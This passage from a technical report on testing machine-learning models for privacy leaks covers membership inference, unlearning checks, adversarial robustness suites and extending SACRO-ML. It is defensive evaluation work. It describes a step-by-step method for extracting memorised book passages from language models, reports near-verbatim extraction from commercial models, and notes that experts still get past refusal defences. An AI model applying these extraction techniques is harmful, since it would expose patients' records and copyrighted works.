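| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA beat chance at every model size but never reached 0.7. Larger models were not consistently safer or riskier under this rule. But when models of all sizes were trained on the same 8.3 million texts, the larger ones were more vulnerable.

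Repeating the training text made a bigger difference. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its full training set and 0.744 after two passes over half of it. A 140-million-parameter model reached 0.797 after ten passes. A hospital with a modest collection of letters would probably train on them several times, so single-pass results may make its model look safer than it would be.

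Hayes and colleagues retrained models with different random seeds and found that, even where the AUC was above chance, many of LiRA's decisions about individual texts changed so often that they were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips.

They then looked for a connection between membership inference and extraction in the 140-million-parameter model. They took the 1,000 texts that LiRA most confidently classified as members, of which 713 were. For each text, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. The highest probability for any member was about 0.0067, so an attacker would need about 340 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting that passage. An earlier version of the paper gave a figure of more than 230,000 attempts, which is inconsistent with that probability. Most of the 1,000 passages had probabilities around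 $10^{-44}$ or lower, so nobody could extract them by repeated sampling.

Hayes and colleagues report no correlation between membership vulnerability and extraction. That describes these 1,000 texts reasonably well, but almost none of them were extractable, which left little variation to correlate with anything. The experiment shows that texts exposed to membership inference may be safe from extraction. It is more important to a checker whether texts that pass a membership test may be extractable, and finding out would require measuring extraction on the texts that LiRA missed.

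### Whole books from open-weight models

Much larger models do reproduce long stretches of their training data. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They used 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection on which several developers had trained. They picked half the books at random and the rest deliberately, including popular titles and books whose authors were suing over AI training.

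Their procedure works through a whole book:

1. Take a window of 100 tokens from the start of the book.
2. Give the model the first 50 tokens and compute the probability that it produces the next 50 word for word.
3. Count the passage as extracted if the probability is at least 0.1%, or one attempt in 1,000.
4. Move the window forward by ten characters and repeat to the end.

The tester can calculate the passage's probability from the model's token probabilities in one pass, without generating any text. This is much more informative than sampling. If she sampled 300 times and never saw the passage, its probability could still be as high as 1% per attempt, by the rule of three.

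The table shows the share of two novels that lay within passages above three probability thresholds. All three models had trained on Books3.

| Model | Novel | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
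| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Averages hide how much memorisation varies between books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but it had memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. It generated a nearly exact copy of the whole *Harry Potter* novel from the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. D", with a similarity of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This was an extreme case, and most of the 200 books showed little or no memorisation in most models. A tester who sampled a few hundred of the hospital's letters at random could easily miss the few that the model has memorised.

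To check that high probabilities came from training, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues ran the same procedure on books published after the Llama models' training cut-off. In one such novel, no passage had a probability as high as one in a quadrillion, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

Microsoft's Phi 4, another control, had not trained on whole copyrighted books, but it could still complete a few passages of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by Ta-Nehisi Coates. These were quotations from sources such as the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, and Phi 4's training data very probably included them from other pages. A membership test should classify the book as one Phi 4 did not train on, but an attacker could still extract those passages.

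Cooper, Lemley and colleagues ran no membership attacks, so none of this shows a large model passing a strong membership test and then reproducing a private record. A model would probably fail such a test badly on the novels it has memorised most heavily, because it gives them much higher probabilities than it gives any unseen novel. The risk of a misleading pass is greatest for text like the Obama quotation, or a paragraph that doctors have pasted into many letters.

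The result of an extraction test also depends on how the tester chooses the model's output. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, so the model gives the same answer every time. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) compared greedy decoding with the probability method for Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*. Greedy decoding extracted 7.2% of passages, while the probability method counted 20.9% as extracted.

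Keeping the weights private doesn't necessarily prevent extraction. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered thousands of words of the same *Harry Potter* novel, nearly word for word, from each of four commercial models from 2025. The longest continuous block ranged from 821 words for GPT-4.1 to 9,070 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Unlearning judged by membership tests

Suppose Daniel asks the hospital to remove his letters from the model. The surest way is to delete them and retrain from the beginning, but that is expensive for a large model. Machine unlearning adjusts the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the deleted records. Developers then need to show that the adjustment worked, often with a membership attack.

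*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) is a typical example. The researchers made an image classifier forget one category of pictures and ran an attack based on the model's confidence. The attack classified 99% of the forgotten pictures as non-members, which they took as a sign that their method had effectively removed the information.

That figure alone cannot support the conclusion. An attack that labeled every picture a non-member would produce a score of 100% on any model, even one that had forgotten nothing. To interpret the score, a tester needs the same attack's scores on the original model and on a model retrained without the pictures.

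An attack that fails after unlearning may also have failed on the original model. *UNO* (2025) ran a loss-based attack against image generators before and after unlearning. The AUC was close to 0.5 both times, so the original models would have passed a test meant to show that unlearning had worked. The same problem could easily arise with a language model that has seen each text only once, since even LiRA's AUC was only 0.55 for the largest model that Hayes and colleagues tested.

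For language models, testers often use a score called min-k%, which averages the log-probabilities of the least likely tokens in a text. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) points out that the AUC of this score measures only how well it separates forgotten text from retained text, not whether the model still holds the forgotten information. Aggressive unlearning can also make all the model's probabilities collapse, which makes the score hard to interpret.

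Other tests can give a different result. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) compared ordinary membership attacks, which query only the original model, with attacks that query the model both before and after unlearning. In experiments on image classifiers, the attacks that used both versions did better. The difference between the versions revealed information about the deleted records, even though the developer had removed them by retraining. Many of the remaining records also became easier to identify as members.

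*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found a similar danger across five unlearning methods and six datasets. Unlearning some records could make the retained ones more vulnerable to membership inference. The paper's attack compares a model's predictions before and after unlearning and sorts records into three groups: deleted, retained and never seen. If the hospital removes Daniel's letters from its model, testing only those letters will not show whether the change has exposed another patient. The hospital should also assume that anyone who downloaded the first version still has it.

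*Leak@k* (2025) reached a different conclusion about language models by changing how the tester collects answers. Most evaluations of unlearning, the paper says, use greedy decoding, which gives one answer to each question. *Leak@k* tested models that sample their answers, with an attacker who can ask repeatedly, and concluded that unlearned models do not forget under these conditions. The earlier arithmetic shows why the two tests can disagree. If Daniel's diagnosis appears in 1% of sampled answers, a greedy test may never show it, and an average over answers will report a leak of only 1%, but an attacker who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing it.

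Nearly all unlearning evaluations delete records picked at random, and *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) shows that this tends to underestimate leakage. The original model hardly memorised most of these records, so the unlearning method has little to remove. A fairer test would delete the records that the original model memorised most strongly.

Unlearning can also leave a new signal. If the model answers questions about most patients normally but gives an odd refusal when someone asks about Daniel, the refusal suggests that the hospital removed his letters. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tests for such signals with a simulated attacker that tries to tell whether a record was unlearned. The attacker sees only the model's written answers and looks for several kinds of abnormality, including refusals. The test compares these answers with answers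 to similar questions about invented people who appear nowhere in the training data. An unusually low probability for Daniel's text could make the result of a standard membership attack wrongly reassuring, because a model that had never seen his letters might not assign such a low probability.

### What a calibrated test can show

A membership test can give strong evidence that a model has memorised something if the tester knows the test's false positive rate. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that most tests on large language models don't meet this requirement. Measuring the rate directly requires models trained without the text in question, and retraining a large model is impractical.

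Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, use a different comparison. They score the text in question and a set of control texts that the model has certainly not seen. The controls must resemble the text in source, format and length, and none may have a near copy in the training data. If $N$ is the number of controls and $k$ of them score at least as high as the text, then

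$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + k}{N + 1}.$$

The tester claims memorisation only if $\hat{p}$ is at or below a false positive rate she chose in advance. If the text were just another unseen text like the controls, its score would be equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance of a false claim would be at most that rate.

Letters that the hospital held back from training could serve as controls. With 999 of them, $\hat{p}$ is 0.5% if four score at least as high as Daniel's letter, and 0.1%, the lowest possible value, if none do. The rate applies to each letter separately, so if the tester checked 10,000 letters at the 0.1% level and the model had memorised none of them, she should expect about ten false claims.

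This test also avoids part of the problem that copies cause for LiRA, because it compares Daniel's letter with control letters whose content the model never saw in any form. If the model learned a paragraph from 20 pasted copies, that paragraph can still stand out from the controls.

Without controls, researchers can easily mistake predictable text for memorised text. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data are public, on passages from Wikipedia. With greedy decoding, the model reproduced the next ten tokens of 7.5% of the passages it had trained on. The calibrated false positive rate was 1.8%, so about 24% of the apparent extractions could be false positives. In an extreme case, the prompt itself contains the passage and asks the model to repeat it. The chat version of OLMo 2 32B did this equally well for passages inside and outside its training data,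 so the repetition was not evidence of memorisation.

They set the threshold for a single book using a similar book the model had not seen. For 50-token passages and Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds were between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$. A passage with a probability of $10^{-20}$ can therefore be good evidence of memorisation, although no attacker could extract it by sampling. They recommend using the term "extractable memorization" only when the text passes the calibrated test and is almost certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts.

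A text that stays below the threshold might still be extracted with another prompt or another way of choosing tokens. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues stress that the test limits false positives but not false negatives.

Combining many weak signals can also reveal more than testing single records. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, combined the scores of individual paragraphs to decide whether whole documents or datasets were in the training data. They reported success on both pre-trained models and fine-tuned ones (existing models trained further on a smaller dataset). Suppose a single letter gives an AUC of 0.556, about the level in the billion-parameter experiment. If the hospital has 100 letters about Daniel and their scores are independent, adding the scores raises the AUC to about 0.92. Real letters about one patient overlap, so the gain would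 be smaller, but an attacker might still be able to tell whether Daniel was a patient even when the result for single letters is near chance.

An attacker can also use membership scores for extraction, by generating a large amount of text and using the scores to pick out what probably came from the training data. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, argue that researchers should judge the scores on this task as well as on standard membership benchmarks. SAFR AI's *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs* reports that strong membership attacks helped recover more than half of the training set from fine-tuned models. The hospital would probably fine-tune a model to write its letters, so the weak results for models that saw each web page once may be a poor guide to its risk.

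## The same problem with manipulated inputs

An attacker can sometimes make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. Unlike membership inference, this attack reveals nothing about the training data. But researchers who harden classifiers against it also need to know whether a model that resists one attack will resist others. For years they have tested hardened models on attacks that were not used in training.

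### Adversarial training

The standard defence is adversarial training (which can make membership inference easier, as the earlier experiments found). The developer repeats two steps:

1. For each training image, she searches for the change, within a fixed limit, that raises the model's loss the most.
2. She adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its loss on the changed images.

Write $x_i$ for an image, $y_i$ for its correct label, $\delta$ for a change and $\Delta$ for the set of changes within the limit. If $\ell$ is the loss, she wants the parameters $\theta$ that achieve

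$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell(f_\theta(x_i + \delta), y_i).$$

The search in the first step usually uses projected gradient descent, or PGD. The developer calculates which way to adjust each pixel to raise the loss and takes a small step in that direction. If the result breaks the limit, she moves it back to the nearest allowed image. She may repeat this 10 to 50 times and still miss the worst change, so the model learns to resist only the changes her search finds.

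The limit on an attacker's changes determines the kind of attack. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) uses two limits for CIFAR-10, whose images each consist of 3,072 colour values between 0 and 255. The first allows the attacker to change every value by up to 4. The second allows changes to any values as long as they total no more than 2,000, which is enough to turn seven values from 0 to 255. Changing every value by 4 would total 12,288, about six times the second limit.

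### Resisting one kind of change

The table shows the percentage of test images that Tramèr and Boneh's models classified correctly. In the last column, the attacker may use whichever kind of change works on each image.

| Trained against | Unaltered images | Small changes everywhere | Large changes in a few places | Either kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Small changes everywhere | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
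| Large changes in a few places | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

A tester who tried only small changes across the whole input would have rated the second model highest, although it resisted large changes in a few places only 16.4% of the time. Protection carried over much better from large changes to small ones. Training against both kinds gave the best overall result, but the model resisted each kind less often than a model trained against that kind alone.

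Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data this conflict is unavoidable. In their example, an input has one strong feature that usually matches the label and many weak features that each lean slightly towards it. A large change in one place can reverse the strong feature, while small changes everywhere can reverse all the weak ones. Let $a$ be the probability that a classifier answers "yes" when the strong feature points to yes and the weak ones to no, and let $b$ be the probability that it answers "yes" when they point the other way round. If the two labels are equally common, its accuracy is

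$$\frac{a + (1-b)}{2} \ \text{ with the weak features reversed,} \qquad \frac{b + (1-a)}{2} \ \text{ with the strong one reversed.}$$

These add up to exactly 1. A classifier that is right 90% of the time against one attack is therefore right at most 10% of the time against the other. The trade-off is less extreme on real images, as the 61.1% in the table shows.

An attacker can also combine different kinds of change. Tramèr and Boneh trained another CIFAR-10 model to resist both small changes across the whole image and slight rotations and shifts. The model classified 65.7% of images correctly when the attacker had to choose one kind of change for each image. Accuracy fell to 56.0% when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both, a drop that testing each kind separately would not have revealed.

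### Training against several kinds at once

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) added a third limit, on the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It lies between the other two because it rules out very large changes in a few places and allows somewhat less change spread over the whole image.

A developer could run a separate search for each kind of change and train on all the results, or only on the most damaging one. Maini and colleagues instead combined the searches. At every step, their method tries one move of each kind and keeps whichever raises the loss most. On CIFAR-10, the resulting model was right 47.0% of the time against an attacker who could use any of the three kinds. Training on all the separate results gave 40.6%, and training on the most damaging one gave 34.9%. (Their limits were looser than Tramèr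 and Boneh's, so the two sets of accuracies are not comparable.)

The broader protection reduced accuracy on unaltered images. The model that scored 47.0% classified 81.1% of them correctly. A model trained only under the third limit classified 90.2% correctly but scored 27.5% against the three kinds together.

Training against several kinds of change also takes more computation. The computation for Tramèr and Boneh's methods grows in proportion to the number of kinds. Maini and colleagues describe their method as no more complex than standard adversarial training, although each step computes the loss once for every kind. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) presents a method that adjusts, during training, which attacks to sample. It reports similar or better robustness than earlier methods, in several cases with much less computation.

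Sometimes protection does extend to a kind of change that the developer left out. Maini and colleagues trained a model to read handwritten digits, using only the first two limits in training, then attacked it with PGD under the third. Its accuracy was only about 2% lower than that of a model trained on all three.

### Attacks that fail in different ways

A model can also resist one search method and fail against another under the same limit on changes to the input. Maini and colleagues used a version of PGD to train a CIFAR-10 model against large changes in a few places of an image. The model was right 69.1% of the time against PGD, but its accuracy fell to 7.9% when they added two attacks that do not use gradients.

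Tramèr and Boneh found a case where testing with a single attack would have ranked two models in the wrong order. Both models classify handwritten digits, but only one was trained under the third limit. The table shows each model's accuracy under that limit.

| Trained against | PGD | Worst result from three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes under the third limit | 74.7% | 71.8% |
| Small changes everywhere | 78.1% | 11.3% |

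The second model had learned to ignore any pixel value below about 30% of the maximum. Most pixels in these images are black, so a slight change to one of them doesn't affect the output, and the gradient there is zero. PGD relies on the gradient, so it can't show the attacker which pixels to change. An attacker who uses only the predicted label can still find them. Researchers call this gradient masking. Like confidence masking in privacy defences, it removes the signal that the standard attack uses but leaves the weakness in place.

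Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed a suite called AutoAttack to reduce this risk. It combines four attacks that the tester does not have to tune:

- **APGD with the usual loss** is a version of PGD that shortens its steps when progress stalls.
- **APGD with a ratio loss** uses the same search but a loss that a model's extreme confidence cannot flatten. It aims at particular wrong categories.
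- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- **Square Attack** tries random changes and uses only the model's scores, so it needs no gradients.

The ratio loss deals with a simple way of masking gradients. Suppose a model scores three categories 10, 6 and 2, which gives the first a probability of about 98%. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of the model's decisions, but the probability of the other categories falls to about $10^{-174}$. At normal precision the computer rounds this to zero, and the gradient of the usual loss disappears. For a correctly classified image with scores $z_1 > z_2 > z_3$, the simplest form of the ratio loss is

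$$-\frac{z_1 - z_2}{z_1 - z_3},$$

which is −0.5 both before and after the multiplication.

AutoAttack counts an image as resistant only if all four attacks fail on it. The table gives results for four published CIFAR-10 models, all tested with small changes across all pixels (up to about 8 on a scale of 0 to 255).

| Model | APGD, usual loss | APGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
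|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Defence A | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| Defence B | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
| Defence C | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% | 15.5% |

Defences A and B, which classify 93.5% and 79.3% of unaltered images correctly, each resist one attack almost completely and do badly against another. Defence C classifies 71.4% of images correctly under Square Attack, but almost none under either version of APGD. Against defence B, Square Attack did better than the three attacks that use gradients, even though it uses less information. A tester should take this as a sign of masking, just as when the gap attack beats a membership attack that uses confidence scores. The four attacks together also caused errors on more images than Square Attack alone, because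 different attacks succeeded on different images.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components. It gave a lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one, where the difference was 0.03 percentage points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. Its four attacks all search within a single limit that the tester sets, so a good result is still little evidence of resistance to other kinds of change.

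### Attacks held out from training

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduces a benchmark for how well protection extends to new kinds of change. It consists of six attacks that developers are not supposed to train against. One makes large changes in a few places, and the others warp the image, alter its JPEG encoding, or add fog, snow or a striped texture. The attacker chooses the details of each change to do the most damage.

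Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so Kang and colleagues compare a model with the best that adversarial training achieves against the same attack. They test six sizes of change. If $\mathrm{Acc}_k$ is the model's accuracy at size $k$ and $\mathrm{ATA}_k$ is the best accuracy of models trained against that attack, the score is

$$100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}_k}.$$

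A score of 50 means the model is about half as accurate under that attack as models trained specifically to resist it. Testing several sizes of change matters because a model can appear to resist a new attack when the changes are small but fail when they are larger.

Kang and colleagues trained 48 models on a 100-category set of photographs. The table shows some of their results.

| Trained against | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against small changes everywhere | Mean score against the six held-out attacks |
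|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Small changes everywhere, limit 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Small changes everywhere, limit 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Small changes everywhere, limit 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Adversarial training helped against attacks that the developer had not used. But raising the training limit from 4 to 16 improved the score against the attack used in training by 17 points and lowered the score against the held-out attacks by about 5. A developer who tracked only the first score would have thought the model was becoming safer. The best held-out score in these experiments was 50.7, from a model trained under a limit on the sum of squared changes.

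### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer work still finds that protection depends on which attacks the developer prepared for. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested a spam filter for text messages. A filter trained on messages with inserted characters came within 2.3 percentage points of a fully trained filter on other attacks of the same class, and sometimes did slightly better. It did much worse against other classes of attack, especially those that changed how the text was encoded.

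AutoAttack remains the usual test for image classifiers. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes it as widely accepted and counts 98 hardened CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack to test them against small changes across the whole image. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points for ten RobustBench models, which suggests that they are considerably weaker when the attacker's changes are limited in other ways.

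Newer benchmarks cover more kinds of change. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) uses nine attacks at 20 strengths and ranks models separately by average and worst-case performance. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) trains models against one kind of change and tests them on 23.

A fixed suite can still miss a defence that its designers did not anticipate. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) examines models with extra "dummy" categories. AutoAttack tries to push an image out of its correct category, and the image most easily lands in a dummy category, which does the defender no harm. The model therefore looks much more robust than it is. An attacker who knows about the dummies can aim for a real but incorrect category instead.

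The same pattern appears in language models' refusals. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that human experts still routinely get past defences that automated attacks failed to break.

### What privacy testers can borrow

AutoAttack's design suggests choosing privacy attacks that fail in different ways. For a tester who already runs LiRA, adding a label-only attack would therefore guard against masking better than adding RMIA, which relies on the same confidence scores as LiRA.

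The tester also has to adapt her attacks to the defence and check that they have run long enough to work. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a checklist for manipulated inputs that includes adaptive attacks, varied attacks and evidence that each has converged. Maini and colleagues found that restarting their attacks up to ten times lowered accuracy by 5% to 10% across their models, which shows why convergence matters. For LiRA, a similar check would be to add shadow models until the result stops improving.

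Kang and colleagues' results support keeping some attacks out of development, especially if the hospital's researcher has used LiRA to choose her settings. *RobustBench* (2020) warns that some attacks may also have overfitted to a few models that everyone tested repeatedly. Much of the evidence on membership inference comes from CIFAR-10, so privacy testers have reason to worry about overfitting too.

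The scoring does not transfer as easily. Anyone can check whether an attack on an image classifier has worked by entering the altered image and reading the label, provided the change is small enough that the original label is still correct. One success proves that the model fails on that image. Adding a useless attack to AutoAttack would waste computing time but would not make a robust model look weak.

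By contrast, a membership attack may name Daniel by chance, and adding a useless attack to a privacy suite would add lucky hits. Privacy testers therefore can't do what AutoAttack does and count any hit as a success. They have to judge each attack against a baseline, which differs between attacks.

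## How to extend a suite of simulated attacks

To test for more than membership inference without writing every attack itself, the hospital could start from SACRO-ML (formerly AI-SDC), a suite built for trusted research environments. Smith and colleagues explain that these environments needed their own suite because most existing toolkits worked only with certain types of model and took considerable expertise to run and interpret. Those toolkits also concentrated on average risk, whereas output checkers are used to checking every cell of a table for a person who might stand out.

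### What SACRO-ML contains

SACRO-ML 2.0.1, released in September 2026, checks a model's settings before training and attacks the model afterwards.

The settings checker warns a researcher when she chooses a risky setting. Staff of the research environment set the limits in a file that she can read but not change. If they require at least five patients in each leaf of a decision tree and she allows one, SACRO-ML produces a report that recommends against release. It also detects when she has changed a setting without retraining the model.

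The current release includes these attacks:

- LiRA.
- QMIA, a membership attack that needs no shadow models. It uses regression to estimate how confident the model would be about a record like Daniel's if it had never seen it, and flags him if the actual confidence is unusually high.
- An attribute inference attack.
- Structural attacks, which look for warning signs like those that Preen and Smith identified.

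The 2025 documentation, SACRO-ML's *Attacks* (2025), also lists the worst-case membership attack. None of these attempts reconstruction, property inference or model extraction.

All the attacks share one interface. The tester puts the model, its training data and its test data into an object called the target, which she can pass to any attack. The attack returns its results and writes a JSON report for other software and a PDF report for people. A new attack that accepts the same object can use the suite's existing data handling, measures and report tools. For a model built in another programming language, some attacks need only a file of its predicted probabilities.

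The attacks need test data that the model has never seen, at least 20% of the original records and ideally 30% to 50%. SACRO-ML's documentation rules them out for models that store training records, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, and for models that output only yes or no rather than numerical values. A tester who suspects confidence masking therefore has to find a label-only attack elsewhere.

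Smith and colleagues describe wrappers that automatically applied differential privacy to neural networks built with Keras, a programming library. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of sacro-ml*, the developers later removed the wrappers and added support for PyTorch, another library. A researcher who wants DP-SGD should check that her own training code applies it.

### The attribute risk ratio

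SACRO-ML's *Attribute Attack* describes a test that gives the attacker a record with one missing value. To test hepatitis C status, for example, it works as follows:

1. The attack hides the patient's hepatitis C entry.
2. It tries every possible value and records how confident the model is each time. For a number, such as a blood result, it divides the range into steps.
3. If a single value, or one unbroken range of numbers, makes the model most confident, and that confidence is above a threshold set by the tester, the attack guesses that value. Otherwise it answers "don't know".
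4. A guess about a category counts as correct if it matches the true value. A guess about a number counts if the range lies within 10% of the true value.

The tester runs this on training records and on test records, and divides one success rate by the other to get the attribute risk ratio. If the attack correctly completes 12% of training records and 8% of test records, the ratio is

$$\frac{0.12}{0.08} = 1.5.$$

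SACRO-ML treats only a ratio above 1 as a leak, because any useful model learns some general patterns. The ratio, like the attribute advantage of Yeom and colleagues, leaves out what the model reveals about everyone.

A ratio also doesn't show how many people it is based on. With 1,000 records in each group, 12% and 8% mean 120 and 80 correct guesses, and chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 500 tries. With 100 records in each group, the counts are 12 and 8, and chance would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. Three correct guesses against two would give the same ratio, 1.5. Even if a model leaks nothing, roughly half of the attributes tested will have a ratio above 1 by chance. The tester should report the counts and a significance test along with the ratio.

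### What other suites cover

The table compares SACRO-ML with four other suites. Waheed and colleagues surveyed ML Privacy Meter, ML-Doctor and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) when they designed Amulet. *Resources*, a directory from the US standards institute NIST, lists ART's privacy attacks individually.

| Suite | Membership inference | Attribute inference | Reconstruction | Property inference | Model extraction |
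|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SACRO-ML 2.0.1 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| ML Privacy Meter | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| ART | Yes | Yes | Yes, including rows of a table | None listed | Yes |
| ML-Doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes, typical images | No | Yes |
| Amulet | Yes | Yes | Yes, an average record for each category | Yes | Yes |

A suite can contain many attacks and still test for only one kind of leak. Conti, Li and Picek built a platform with 77 membership attacks, whose average accuracy ranged from 0.5 to 0.9. The platform can identify records that are vulnerable to many of these attacks, but it does not test what else an outsider could learn.

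Amulet is the only suite in the table with property inference, and its design makes it easier to add more attacks. Waheed and colleagues organised it by risk, such as membership inference or model extraction. Each risk has separate folders for attacks, defences and measures of success. A developer can add an attack to the right folder without changing the others. Every defence against a given risk must start in the same way, and an automatic test rejects any defence that doesn't.

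Extending Amulet from images and tables to text involved adding a text data format, a wrapper for large language models, and new attack and defence modules for planted backdoors. Everything else stayed the same. The DP-SGD code, previously tested only on images and tables, ran unmodified on a three-billion-parameter language model. Since defences are also modules, a tester can add one and rerun every attack.

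Waheed and colleagues deliberately chose breadth over depth, so Amulet has only one attack for most aims. Relying on Amulet alone would repeat the problem of premise 1 for each aim, because a better attribute attack might succeed where one has failed. A hospital could keep SACRO-ML's interface and reports and add modules from other suites. It could also look for attacks in OpenDP's *Privacy Attacks Repository*, which sorts published attacks by type of data, type of target and aim, and provides code for some of them.

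### An extension in seven steps

These steps combine published guidance and experiments with inferences from them. The last column shows which is which.

| Step | What the tester does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists what outsiders could want and what access release would give them | Published guidance, written for datasets |
| 2 | Defines a game, a baseline and a measure for each aim | Theory of privacy games |
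| 3 | Adds attacks that use different signals, and one adapted to the hardening | Experiments on privacy defences |
| 4 | Tries each attack on a leaky model and on one that never saw the records | Partly current practice, partly inferred |
| 5 | Keeps some attacks out of the hardening process | Inferred from work on manipulated inputs |
| 6 | Allows for the number of tests | Inferred from general statistics |
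| 7 | Runs the cheapest checks first | Published method for membership inference |

#### Aims, access and baselines

UKAN's *Building disclosure scenarios* (2020) provides useful questions for the first step. They cover what intruders want, what skills and data they have, how they would get access, and what they would have to learn for the disclosure to matter. They also cover whether intruders could reach the same goal more easily in another way, and how errors in the data would affect the attack.

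Daniel's employer has one of Daniel's insurance claims and wants to use it to find out whether he has HIV. If the claim gives the wrong date for a diagnosis, the record the employer tests will differ from the one in the training data. A simulated attack that uses exact records then overstates what the employer can do, which is acceptable if the tester wants an upper bound. The employer's access depends on how the model is released.

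The tester then turns each aim into a game, with a measure of success and a baseline for how well the attacker could do without the model.

| Aim | Game | Comparison | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Decide whether a clinic patient was in the training data | Random flagging | True positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate, including for the most exposed patients |
| Clinic attendance | Tell clinic patients from the hospital's other patients | Best guess from the same details without the model | Advantage over that guess |
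| Attribute | Fill in a missing value | The same attack on held-back patients, and the best guess without the model | Risk ratio for the held-back comparison, advantage for the guess |
| Reconstruction | Produce a complete record | Matches with held-back patients | Share of training records matched within a fixed tolerance |
| Property | Decide which of two shares the training data had | A coin flip, or public figures | Accuracy over many models |
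| Extraction | Build a copy within a query limit | A model that the company could train on its own data | Agreement on new records |

Attribute inference needs both comparisons, because held-back patients cannot show how much the model tells an employer about people in general.

#### Signals and adaptation

SACRO-ML's membership attacks all start from the model's confidence scores, so the most useful addition is an attack that uses something else. If outsiders will see only labels, the tester needs a label-only attack. If they will have the model file, she should also try an attack that uses the weights.

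The suite should also include at least one attack adapted to the model's defense. An attack on a model trained with DP-SGD should use shadow models trained with the same noise, and if the defense filters the model's scores, the attack should use the predicted labels instead.

#### Missing modules

SACRO-ML has no attacks for property inference, reconstruction or model extraction. The table lists what a module for each would need, along with a model on which the attack should succeed and one on which it should fail.

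| | Property inference | Reconstruction | Model extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Records that the tester can resample into datasets with different shares | Training records and held-back records to compare with the attack's output | Query records from a source open to outsiders, and new records for scoring |
| Shadow models | Two groups, one for each share, trained with the target's settings and hardening | None if the attack works from the weights, many if it learns from examples | None, but one copy for each query limit |
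| Access | Outputs or weights, depending on the release | Usually the weights | Outputs, within the query limit |
| Output | Share of test models sorted correctly, and the smallest difference detected | Matches among training records and among held-back records | Agreement with the original and accuracy, for each number of queries |
| Should succeed on | Datasets with very different shares | A nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its records | A very simple model |
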